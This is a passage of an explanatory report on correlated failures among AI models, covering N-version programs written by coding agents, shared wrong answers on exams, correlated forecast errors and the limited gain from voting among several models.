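Both models describe averages over a population of possible programs, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Two versions might never fail on the same input even though the average pair often does, which Eckhardt and Lee compare to getting two heads from a fair coin. A government choosing between two named suppliers is also not drawing at random from a population. The models give it reason to expect shared failures, but they cannot predict how many those two suppliers will have.

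Measuring θ for each input would require many independently developed programs, which nobody has outside an experiment. Littlewood and colleagues offer a rougher method. They divide the inputs into types, multiply the two versions' failure rates within each type, and average the products, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose satire makes up 1% of messages, and two models each misjudge half of the satire and 0.1% of everything else. The joint failure rate is then 0.25%, as in the first example. Littlewood and colleagues treat this result as the lowest rate an assessor should assume, because inputs within each type usually differ in difficulty too.

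The models also assume that the mix of inputs stays the same. If the hard inputs in the first example rose from 1% to 5% of the total, joint failures would increase fivefold, to 1.25%. But the ratio of joint failures to the number predicted under independence would fall from 70 to 19, because each version would also fail more often on its own. People who learn which messages a screening model misses can deliberately change the mix by sending more of them.

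Eckhardt and Lee assume that a program is always right or always wrong on a given input, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time. This is a smaller problem, since Salako and Strigini note that the same approach works if each version fails on a given input with some probability.

The assumption that the draws are independent is less realistic. If one team asks about the specification, for example, the manager may send the answer to everyone. Salako and Strigini show that such shared influences add another covariance, on each input. This covariance can be positive even when joint failures become less common. Suppose two isolated teams each have a 50% chance of mishandling some input, so both fail 25% of the time. The manager then sends them the same clarification, which has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, both teams succeed, and otherwise both fail.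 Their failures on that input now always coincide, but the chance that both fail has dropped from 25% to 10%.

Boeing had a similar concern when it decided against using different software versions on its 777 airliner. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Salako and Strigini reply that teams that work differently but share some information may do better than either completely isolated teams or a single version.

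## Do programs written by different AI models fail independently?

Separately written programs used to be scarce because each version needed its own team of programmers. Language models can now write them cheaply, so researchers can compare dozens or even thousands of programs for a single task. These comparisons also show fairly clearly whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, because a program's output on a given input is usually plainly right or wrong, which is often not true of a judgment about a message.

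### The missile-launch problem again

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1980s missile-launch experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it edit files, run programs and correct its own work. Five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the routine for comparing decimal numbers, but no hint about which algorithms to use.

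Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced a program that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer on at least one test. According to *reliability via n version programming*, the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random cases. Individually, they did better than the students' programs. Of the 48, 27 never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. But they did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 29.2, above the threshold of about 2.6 for rejecting independence.

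| Programs | Number | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

A single very poor program distorts the overall ratio of 3.7, which looks low next to the students' ratio of ten. That program failed 10,469 times, so its failures would often coincide with another program's by chance alone. Without it, independence would predict only about 30 coincident failures.

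The number 419 appears in every language because programs in all three languages fail on the same 419 inputs. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on these inputs. Sixteen of them fail on no other inputs, and the other two, including the worst program, have additional failures.

Changing the agent made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%). Most of the 907 cross-agent pairs are excluded because the correlation is undefined if either program never fails. Different agents also don't always use models from different developers, since Gemini and OpenCode both ran Google models.

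### The wrong circle

Most of the failing programs went wrong on two of the 15 launch conditions. Condition 9 is met when the radar data include three points, spaced a certain way in the sequence, that do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a similar test with a second radius. The correct check uses the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many of the agents' programs computed the circle that passes through all three.

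The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. In a flat triangle they can be very different. For example, a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

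The fault causes only 419 failures in a million cases, even though flat triangles are common. Error masking probably explains much of this, since a false report about one set of three points changes the result only if all the other sets fit. Testing can easily miss the fault, because a program with this failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems doubtful for the circle, because the specified condition is only that the points can be "contained within or on a circle", not that all three lie on it.

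The specification better explains a smaller fault, in two conditions that involve angles. Knight and Leveson's glossary told programmers that they could measure an angle in either direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the comparison routine uses only six significant digits, so the direction can change the result in borderline cases. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program and failed as a result. This probably accounts for the ten coincident failures outside the 419.

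### How much did voting help?

Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible trios of programs, using a majority vote within each trio. Failures per million cases averaged 131 for a trio, down from 387 for a single program. 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

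Much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one bad program. It failed more often than the other 47 combined, but any two sound programs outvote it. Without it, a single program would fail 173 times on average and a trio about 123 times, so voting would remove less than a third of the failures. Even with it included, voting in trios reduces failures only by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 19 in the students' data.

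Voting does little to protect against the circle fault. A trio fails on all 419 inputs if two or three of its programs have the fault, which by the published totals is true of 31% of trios. The fault appears in 37.5% of programs, so these inputs have a difficulty of 0.375 in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. Because that is below one half, adding programs to the vote helps, but slowly. A vote of five programs would still get these inputs wrong about 27% of the time.

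Choosing the right supplier would have helped more. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, while nearly half of the other 37 had the circle fault. But a buyer could not easily have known this in advance, because exposing the fault takes about 2,400 random cases on average.

These numbers may not carry over to other tasks, because they come from one specification, in which a single geometrical mistake accounts for almost all the overlap. Another problem might lead to no shared mistakes, or to several. Each combination of agent, model and language also produced only one program. A second run of the same model might have avoided the mistake, so the experiment cannot separate differences between models from ordinary variation between runs. The specification has also been public since 1986, so the models may have learned from it, or from other people's solutions, during training.

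### Twelve models and 224 problems

A much broader experiment fills some of these gaps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompts. One prompt simply asked for a solution, one asked the model to reason step by step, and one asked for something unconventional. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, so the twelve models wrote about 200,000 programs in total.

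Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The remaining 19%, which passed the basic tests but failed others, show how much the failures overlap.

For each pair of such programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. On ordinary inputs, the average score from this comparison was 2.04, where zero means independence, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of such pairs rose to 72%.

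The rise from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases overstates the difference, because the score increases with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge cases. The score is the error correlation multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests. The correlation itself rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so errors overlapped somewhat more on edge cases but already overlapped heavily on ordinary tests.

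To find out what this overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the gain from independence a majority vote actually achieves. They call this redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Reliability here means the share of problems on which a program, or a voting group of programs, passes every test. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting helps as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it doesn't help. Effectiveness is negative if the group is less reliable than its average member.

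Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. With independent failures, five programs would have reached roughly 0.95. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and adding two more programs barely changed that share. (The reliability levels need some caution. Only about 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed every test, which is hard to square with an average of 0.88.)

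The same idea applies to average failure rates in the missile-launch experiment, where voting achieved about 66% of the possible reduction across all 48 programs but only about 29% without the worst program.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared groups whose programs had something in common with groups whose programs differed:

| What the programs have in common or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
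|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models clearly helps. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with more copies of their own work. Changing the language helps a little, and changing the prompt makes almost no difference. Asking a model for an unconventional answer does little to change the structure of its code or its failures.

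The choice of models also matters. The best pairing was OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. At the other extreme, groups of five programs from two small models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did worse than their average member. Even the most reliable pair scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98.

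### Same mistake, different symptoms

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs, from 15 problems, to find out why they failed. In one obvious case of overlap, many programs for the same problem used a long loop where a single calculation would do, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

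Low overlap between failures did not always mean that the programs had different flaws. In one problem with low overlap, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Campos (2026), in *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, calls this result an "illusion of diversity". Two models that appear to fail separately on a small set of tests might fail together on other inputs that expose the flaw they share. Brilliant and colleagues found the reverse in the students' programs, where unrelated mistakes sometimes caused failures on the same inputs.

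Some evidence suggests that models make different kinds of mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models, and even different sizes of one model, tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. Campos describes a study of 79,456 faulty programs in which error patterns varied strongly between models and languages. But that study covers compilation and runtime errors, including simple ones such as missing imports, and developers would catch many of these before putting a program into use. Testing may therefore remove many of the errors that distinguish models and leave more of the ones they share. The survey also notes that models learn from human code, including its mistakes, so their bugs often resemble common human ones.

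The choice of problems probably affects these results. Nogueira and colleagues dropped problems that had proved too easy or too hard for earlier AI programs, because such problems would produce few informative failures. They argue that contest problems favor independence, since the specifications are clear and real software is messier. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the others. A group of only the best current models might therefore do better, though this experiment cannot show by how much.

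### Pairing AI programs with human ones

If AI models share weaknesses because they learned from similar material, it might be better to pair a model's program with a person's than with another model's. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three contest problems, comparing about 19,000 programs that people wrote before language models were common with about 40,000 programs by 14 models. It counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, as would happen if a person resolved every disagreement correctly.

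The table gives the number of times less often a pair fails than a single program, for two of the problems:

| Problem and failure rate of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems, although their failures on the second were still far from independent. AI pairs did better than human pairs on the first problem and worse on the second. On the remaining problem, human pairs also did better than AI pairs among the most reliable programs.

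These ratios are fragile because they depend on a few faults. To reach such low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues removed the least reliable programs from each group. With 5,000 tests, any program that fails has a failure rate of at least one in 5,000, so an average of one in 100,000 means that at least 95% of the programs passed every test. The same problem affects their finding that pairing AI programs in different languages works especially well. For C++ and Java on the 3n+1 problem, the gain was 44,378, more than twice what independence would give.

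The test cases show more clearly why mixed pairs help. In the 3n+1 problem, a program receives two numbers and computes a result over the range between them. Human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. That is exactly the number of tests in which the first number is larger than the second, so many programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from the smaller, downloadable models also often failed these tests, but those from the commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. In another problem, nearly every test was hard for the AI programs but not for the human ones, possibly because the models got the output format wrong. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts fewer joint failures when different inputs are hard for each group of programs, as they were here.

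Language models also make it easier to compare versions before release, which Bishop considered useful even without a vote. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, built five versions of a drawing application from one detailed specification, with AI help, and compared them by hand. When a user reduced a color's saturation to zero and raised it again, two versions restored the original hue and two turned it red. The specification hadn't covered this case, and the disagreement exposed the gap. Hickey found that most such gaps appeared as soon as there was a second version to compare with the first. A vote would have been less useful. When a user turned a color fully black and back again, three of the four versions lost the original color, so the majority would have been wrong.

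## How often do models from different developers give the same wrong answer?

The studies of generated code mostly recorded whether two programs failed on the same input, not whether they gave the same wrong output. Multiple-choice exams show both, and researchers have given the same exams to hundreds of models, so most of the evidence on shared errors across developers comes from exams.

The usual measure is error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. It ignores every question that at least one of them gets right, so two good models don't score highly just for giving the same correct answers. If two models picked among the wrong options at random, they would agree a third of the time on questions with four options, three of them wrong, and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

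### Hundreds of models, two exams

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated error agreement for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, run by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
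| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 97.5% |

The Helm average is higher, but models would also agree by chance more often on Helm, because its questions have four options and most of the Hugging Face questions have ten. The two results are much closer when measured as a fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, at about 34% for Hugging Face and 40% for Helm.

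Many of the 349 Hugging Face models share a starting point, since anyone can upload a modified version of someone else's model. Helm is better for comparing separate developers because it concentrates on larger companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Even there, models sold under different brands may not be separate models. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option. A customer who used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

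Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. A model's error here is its rating minus the human rating. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65.

### Which pairs agree most

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a pair of models relates to error agreement, holding the other features fixed. On Hugging Face, agreement was 0.07 higher for pairs from the same company and 0.08 higher for pairs with the same base architecture. On Helm, where many companies keep their architectures secret, agreement was only 0.02 higher for pairs from the same company. In the résumé ratings, the effect of company was too small to distinguish from zero.

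More accurate models also agree more on their errors, even after adjusting for company. The regression includes each model's accuracy and the product of the two accuracies, so the effect of one model's accuracy depends on the other's. The table gives the error agreement that the published coefficients imply for two models from different companies. In the table, a strong model is one standard deviation above average accuracy and a weak model is one below.

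| Pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two average models | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Two weak models | 0.39 | 0.52 |

On Helm, agreement rises steadily with accuracy. On Hugging Face, two strong models agree most, but two weak models agree slightly more than a strong model and a weak one. The Hugging Face pattern therefore partly reflects that models of similar accuracy make similar mistakes, whether they are strong or weak.

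The features in the regression explain about a third of the variation on Hugging Face and three-fifths on Helm, so they predict the result for any particular pair only roughly. The estimates are also less certain than their tiny standard errors imply. The regression treats each of the 60,726 pairs formed by the 349 models as a separate observation, but every model appears in 348 pairs, so one unusual model can shift hundreds of data points.

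### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Unlike error agreement, CAPA covers all the questions, so it has to remove the agreement that arises simply because both models are accurate:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

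Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so they agree on 65.3% of questions in total. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would produce.

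The observed agreement reflects the probabilities each model gives to the answer options. For every question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would agree if each answer were drawn at random from that model's probabilities. If one model gives 51% to A and 49% to B, and the other does the reverse, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly the same. CAPA counts this as about 50% agreement rather than complete disagreement.

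Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with the models from other developers in its group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic exam, and in most tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning exam. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Two simpler measures of similarity also rose with accuracy, but a third, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, stayed flat.

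The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because Goel and colleagues took their data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that supplied the larger of Kim and colleagues' two exams. The Helm results provide more independent confirmation.

### Forecasts that share an outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different developers (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training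 made almost no difference to the results.

The correlation probably overstates how dependent the models are, because both errors contain the same outcome. If an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% has a negative error. If it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than 0% has a positive one. For forecasts p₁ and p₂ and outcome o:

Cov(p₁ − o, p₂ − o) = Cov(p₁, p₂) − Cov(p₁, o) − Cov(p₂, o) + Var(o)

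The last term is positive even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each have a separate clue that points the right way 75% of the time. Each forecasts 75% or 25%, depending on the clue. Whether one clue is misleading doesn't affect the chance that the other is, yet the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.75. The forecasters are about as accurate as the three models, with an average squared error of 0.19 compared with the models' 0.16 to 0.18. Most of the 0.77 correlation could therefore arise without any shared weakness.

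Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and questions that resolved "no" would remove this effect. In the example, both correlations would be zero. Spiro instead compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is fair only if the human correlations were calculated the same way on similar questions. The study's better evidence of a shared weakness is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

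The résumé ratings have the same problem. If the human rater scores one résumé unusually harshly, both models' ratings of it look too high. Records of which exam questions each model got right or wrong mostly avoid this problem, because two models that err at random have uncorrelated records whatever the correct answers are.

### Hard questions and favorite letters

Some exam questions are hard for every model, so failures overlap, just as they do when separately written programs receive hard inputs. CAPA does not remove this overlap, because its chance level is calculated as if a model were equally accurate on every question. Suppose half the questions on a four-option exam are easy and half are hard. If two models get all the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones, and they err independently on the hard half, their CAPA is 0.15 instead of zero.

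Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their result by grouping questions according to how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. Difficulty is less of a concern for error agreement, which covers only questions that both models miss, because difficulty alone would not lead them to choose the same wrong option.

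The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026). Ali compared 24 language models' answers to 500 questions with a statistical model that gives each language model one level of skill and each question its own difficulty, and assumes that nothing else connects the answers. Apart from an effect of the answer letters, the statistical model accounted for nearly all the structure in the records of right and wrong answers. The small remainder depended on a few language models, mainly two pairs of near-duplicates.

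However, Ali estimated each question's difficulty from the language models' own answers. If all 24 models had learned the same falsehood, questions about it would count as hard, so the test can find only weaknesses that some models share and others lack. It could also miss smaller effects. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

The letter effect came largely from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Two models that overuse the same letter will choose the same wrong option on many questions because of its letter rather than its content. Ali corrected for this by asking each question four times, with the correct answer under a different letter each time, and giving credit only if the model was right all four times.

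A preference for certain answer letters on multiple-choice questions is unlikely to explain why more accurate models agree more. *ADAGE* (2026), which tested models on proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, found that larger models had weaker preferences for particular answer positions.

### Tempting options

Wrong options that attract many models are a more serious problem. The chance levels assume that all the wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers often choose them to catch people who half know the answer. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 189 models to estimate the appeal of each option on 31,554 questions. In the basic version of the method, the probability of choosing option k is proportional to exp(aₖθ + cₖ), where θ is the model's ability, cₖ is the option's general appeal, and aₖ is how that appeal changes with ability.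 For example, in one science question where the right answer is the Sun, Saturn attracts models with partial knowledge.

Fei and colleagues ranked the models using only their wrong answers. The result had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all their answers. Two equally able models will therefore tend to choose the same wrong options, even if they were trained on different sources. This would also explain why models on Hugging Face agree more when their accuracy is similar.

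Tempting wrong options may also help explain why more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. On the Arabic questions in *ADAGE*, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose wrong options that nearly matched the right answer much more often than unrelated ones, while a version about a hundredth of its size showed no such preference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers closer to the right one, and that their measure does not account for this.

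If both models choose the same tempting wrong option, knowing why doesn't help the government in the screening example. But exam results may not apply to the messages it screens, because an exam gives both models the same tempting option, while a message comes with no list of options. Models can still fail together without such a list, since programs written by different models fail on the same tests, but they may well give identical wrong answers less often.

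Some reports also compare agreement with too low a chance level. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, some of the agreement is automatic. The share is always 100% when only one model misses a question, and three models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 63%, not 33%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 87% unless most questions were missed by only one or two models.

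### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. This effect grows as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, and every model answers those 20 correctly. Two weak models also both miss 300 other questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of them, as chance predicts. They appear to agree on 120 of 320 shared errors, or 38%. Two strong models both miss only 40 other questions, so at the same chance rate they appear to agree on about 33 of 60, or 56%. The strong pair's measured agreement is about one and a half times the weak pair's, even though both pairs match on real mistakes only as often as chance predicts.

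Gorbett and colleagues provide evidence that faulty answer keys do not fully explain why models share errors. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 on a dataset of simple, carefully checked facts with almost no labeling errors, compared with 0.24 on the dataset with the most doubtful labels. This comparison does not test whether faulty keys contribute to the rise in shared errors with accuracy. Testing that would require repeating the leaderboard studies on questions whose keys someone had checked.

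The grading software can also be wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* describes a grading program that looked for the first letter in each reply and misread long answers. Correcting it changed models' accuracy by five percentage points on average, and one model's by 26.

When a task calls for judgment, there may be no answer key that is certain to be right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automated graders with human raters and found correlated errors across different kinds of grader. The graders may share a real weakness, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. The data were not enough to separate these causes. Message screening has the same difficulty, because whether a satirical post counts as incitement depends partly on which official decides.

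### Do abler models still make more similar mistakes?

The models in the two leaderboard studies mostly date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models certainly still share errors. In June 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reported the average error correlation among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7:

| Exam | Models from the same family | Models from different families |
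|---|---|---|
| Mix of four easier exams | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Changing the model family reduced the correlation only a little. These averages combine expensive and cheap models, so they don't show whether the best models' errors were more alike than the other models' errors.

Correlations from different studies can't be compared directly, because researchers calculate them in different ways. For 67 models on a mathematics exam, the ordinary correlation between two models' right-or-wrong records averaged 0.53. The tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each right-or-wrong result comes from an underlying continuous score with a cutoff, averaged 0.78 for the same answers.

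Gorbett and colleagues published a newer measurement in November 2026, using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it represents a statement as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The share of false statements that both models accepted differed much less, at 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). It ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so it depended far more on which two models were paired than on whether they came from different families.

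The few 2026 results that bear directly on capability are mixed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the graders' errors remained correlated when the researchers used each vendor's more capable version. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT models with three Claude models. The two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT more often than expected by chance, but Ding did not find this for the largest. Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

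*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found little overlap between the best models. It scored how far models' responses deviated from the target on 62 tasks. These scores had an average correlation of 0.90 among the models that did worse, but only 0.12 between the two best, Claude and Gemini. The lower figure comes from a single pair of models, and with so few tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

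In generated code, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer of their failures with other models, which seems to contradict the exam results. The two findings may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, whereas Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with a group that was mostly weaker. In the coding study, the least similar pair, which combined the strongest model with a middling one, scored 0.80 on the measure of shared failure, compared with 2.40 for the most similar pair of weak models. The Hugging Face regression also implies that a strong model and a weak one agree less than two weak ones do. A fairer test would compare the best coding models with each other.

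*Three Ceilings* (2026) gives a plausible reason to expect a rise in the proportion of errors that models share. It assumes that as models improve, they lose errors peculiar to one model faster than errors common to all. More training might correct a gap in one model's knowledge, for example, but not a falsehood repeated in most of the available text. The paper supports this assumption mainly with the 2025 leaderboard results, so it adds an explanation but little new evidence.

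Better models may fail together less often even if their errors become more alike. Suppose two models each err on 20% of messages with an error correlation of 0.3, and their successors err on 5% with a correlation of 0.6. The rate at which both are wrong falls from 8.8% to 3.1%. But when the first model is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong rises from 44% to 62%. The government would see fewer mistakes, but a second model would correct a smaller share of them.

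## How much does a group of different models gain over the best single one?

If a second model repeats many of the first one's mistakes, a government could try to compensate by putting every message to a vote among nine models. This helps only if the extra votes add information. With three copies of the same model, the second and third votes add nothing to the first.

Pollsters have a similar problem, because ten people from one street tell them less than ten people from all over the country. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for surveys also works for models:

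effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average error correlation over all pairs. The formula comes from the variance, across cases, of the share of models that are wrong. If the models have equal error rates and every pair has correlation φ, this variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, where σ² is the variance of one model's errors. For n independent models it would be σ²/n. The effective number of votes is the n that makes these two variances equal. It is k if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they coincide exactly. As k grows it approaches 1/φ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of models is worth more than 2.5 votes.

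*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to one model that attempts the same competition problem several times. Eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and asking for a different strategy on each attempt did not help. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models. The three signals were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal.

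The formula measures how independent the votes are, not how accurate they are, so nine people who guess at random count as nine votes. It also doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. Three models that each err on 10% of messages, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, count as 1.9 votes, but their majority could err on 3.7% of messages or on 11.1%.

### Nine models, about two votes

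Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was language inference, with 1,000 items from each of three collections. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. In a further test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot replies.

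| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-model vote | Accuracy of the best single model | Accuracy of the vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, voting did improve on the average accuracy of the nine models, from 67.5% to 72.0%. This is roughly the gain one would expect from two independent votes. A majority of three independent judges, each with that average accuracy, would be right 75% of the time.

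The best single model, however, equaled the vote on MNLI and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other tests. A buyer needs labeled cases to identify the best model, and it changes with the task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Kohli chose the best model on the same items used to measure its accuracy, which slightly overstates that accuracy. A buyer with no labeled cases can still use a vote to somewhat reduce the risk of relying on a poor model.

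Most of that protection comes from the first few models. On MNLI, an average group of five was worth 1.96 votes, and the last four added only 0.22. For six of the nine models, accuracy rose when Kohli dropped that model alone. Kohli also tried weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, and estimating each model's typical errors from the votes alone, but neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the one with independent errors.

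A unanimous vote was more reliable than a split one, but much less reliable than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9%, compared with about 0.02% under independence. When at least one model dissented, the vote was wrong on 37% of those items.

### Ambiguous items and human voters

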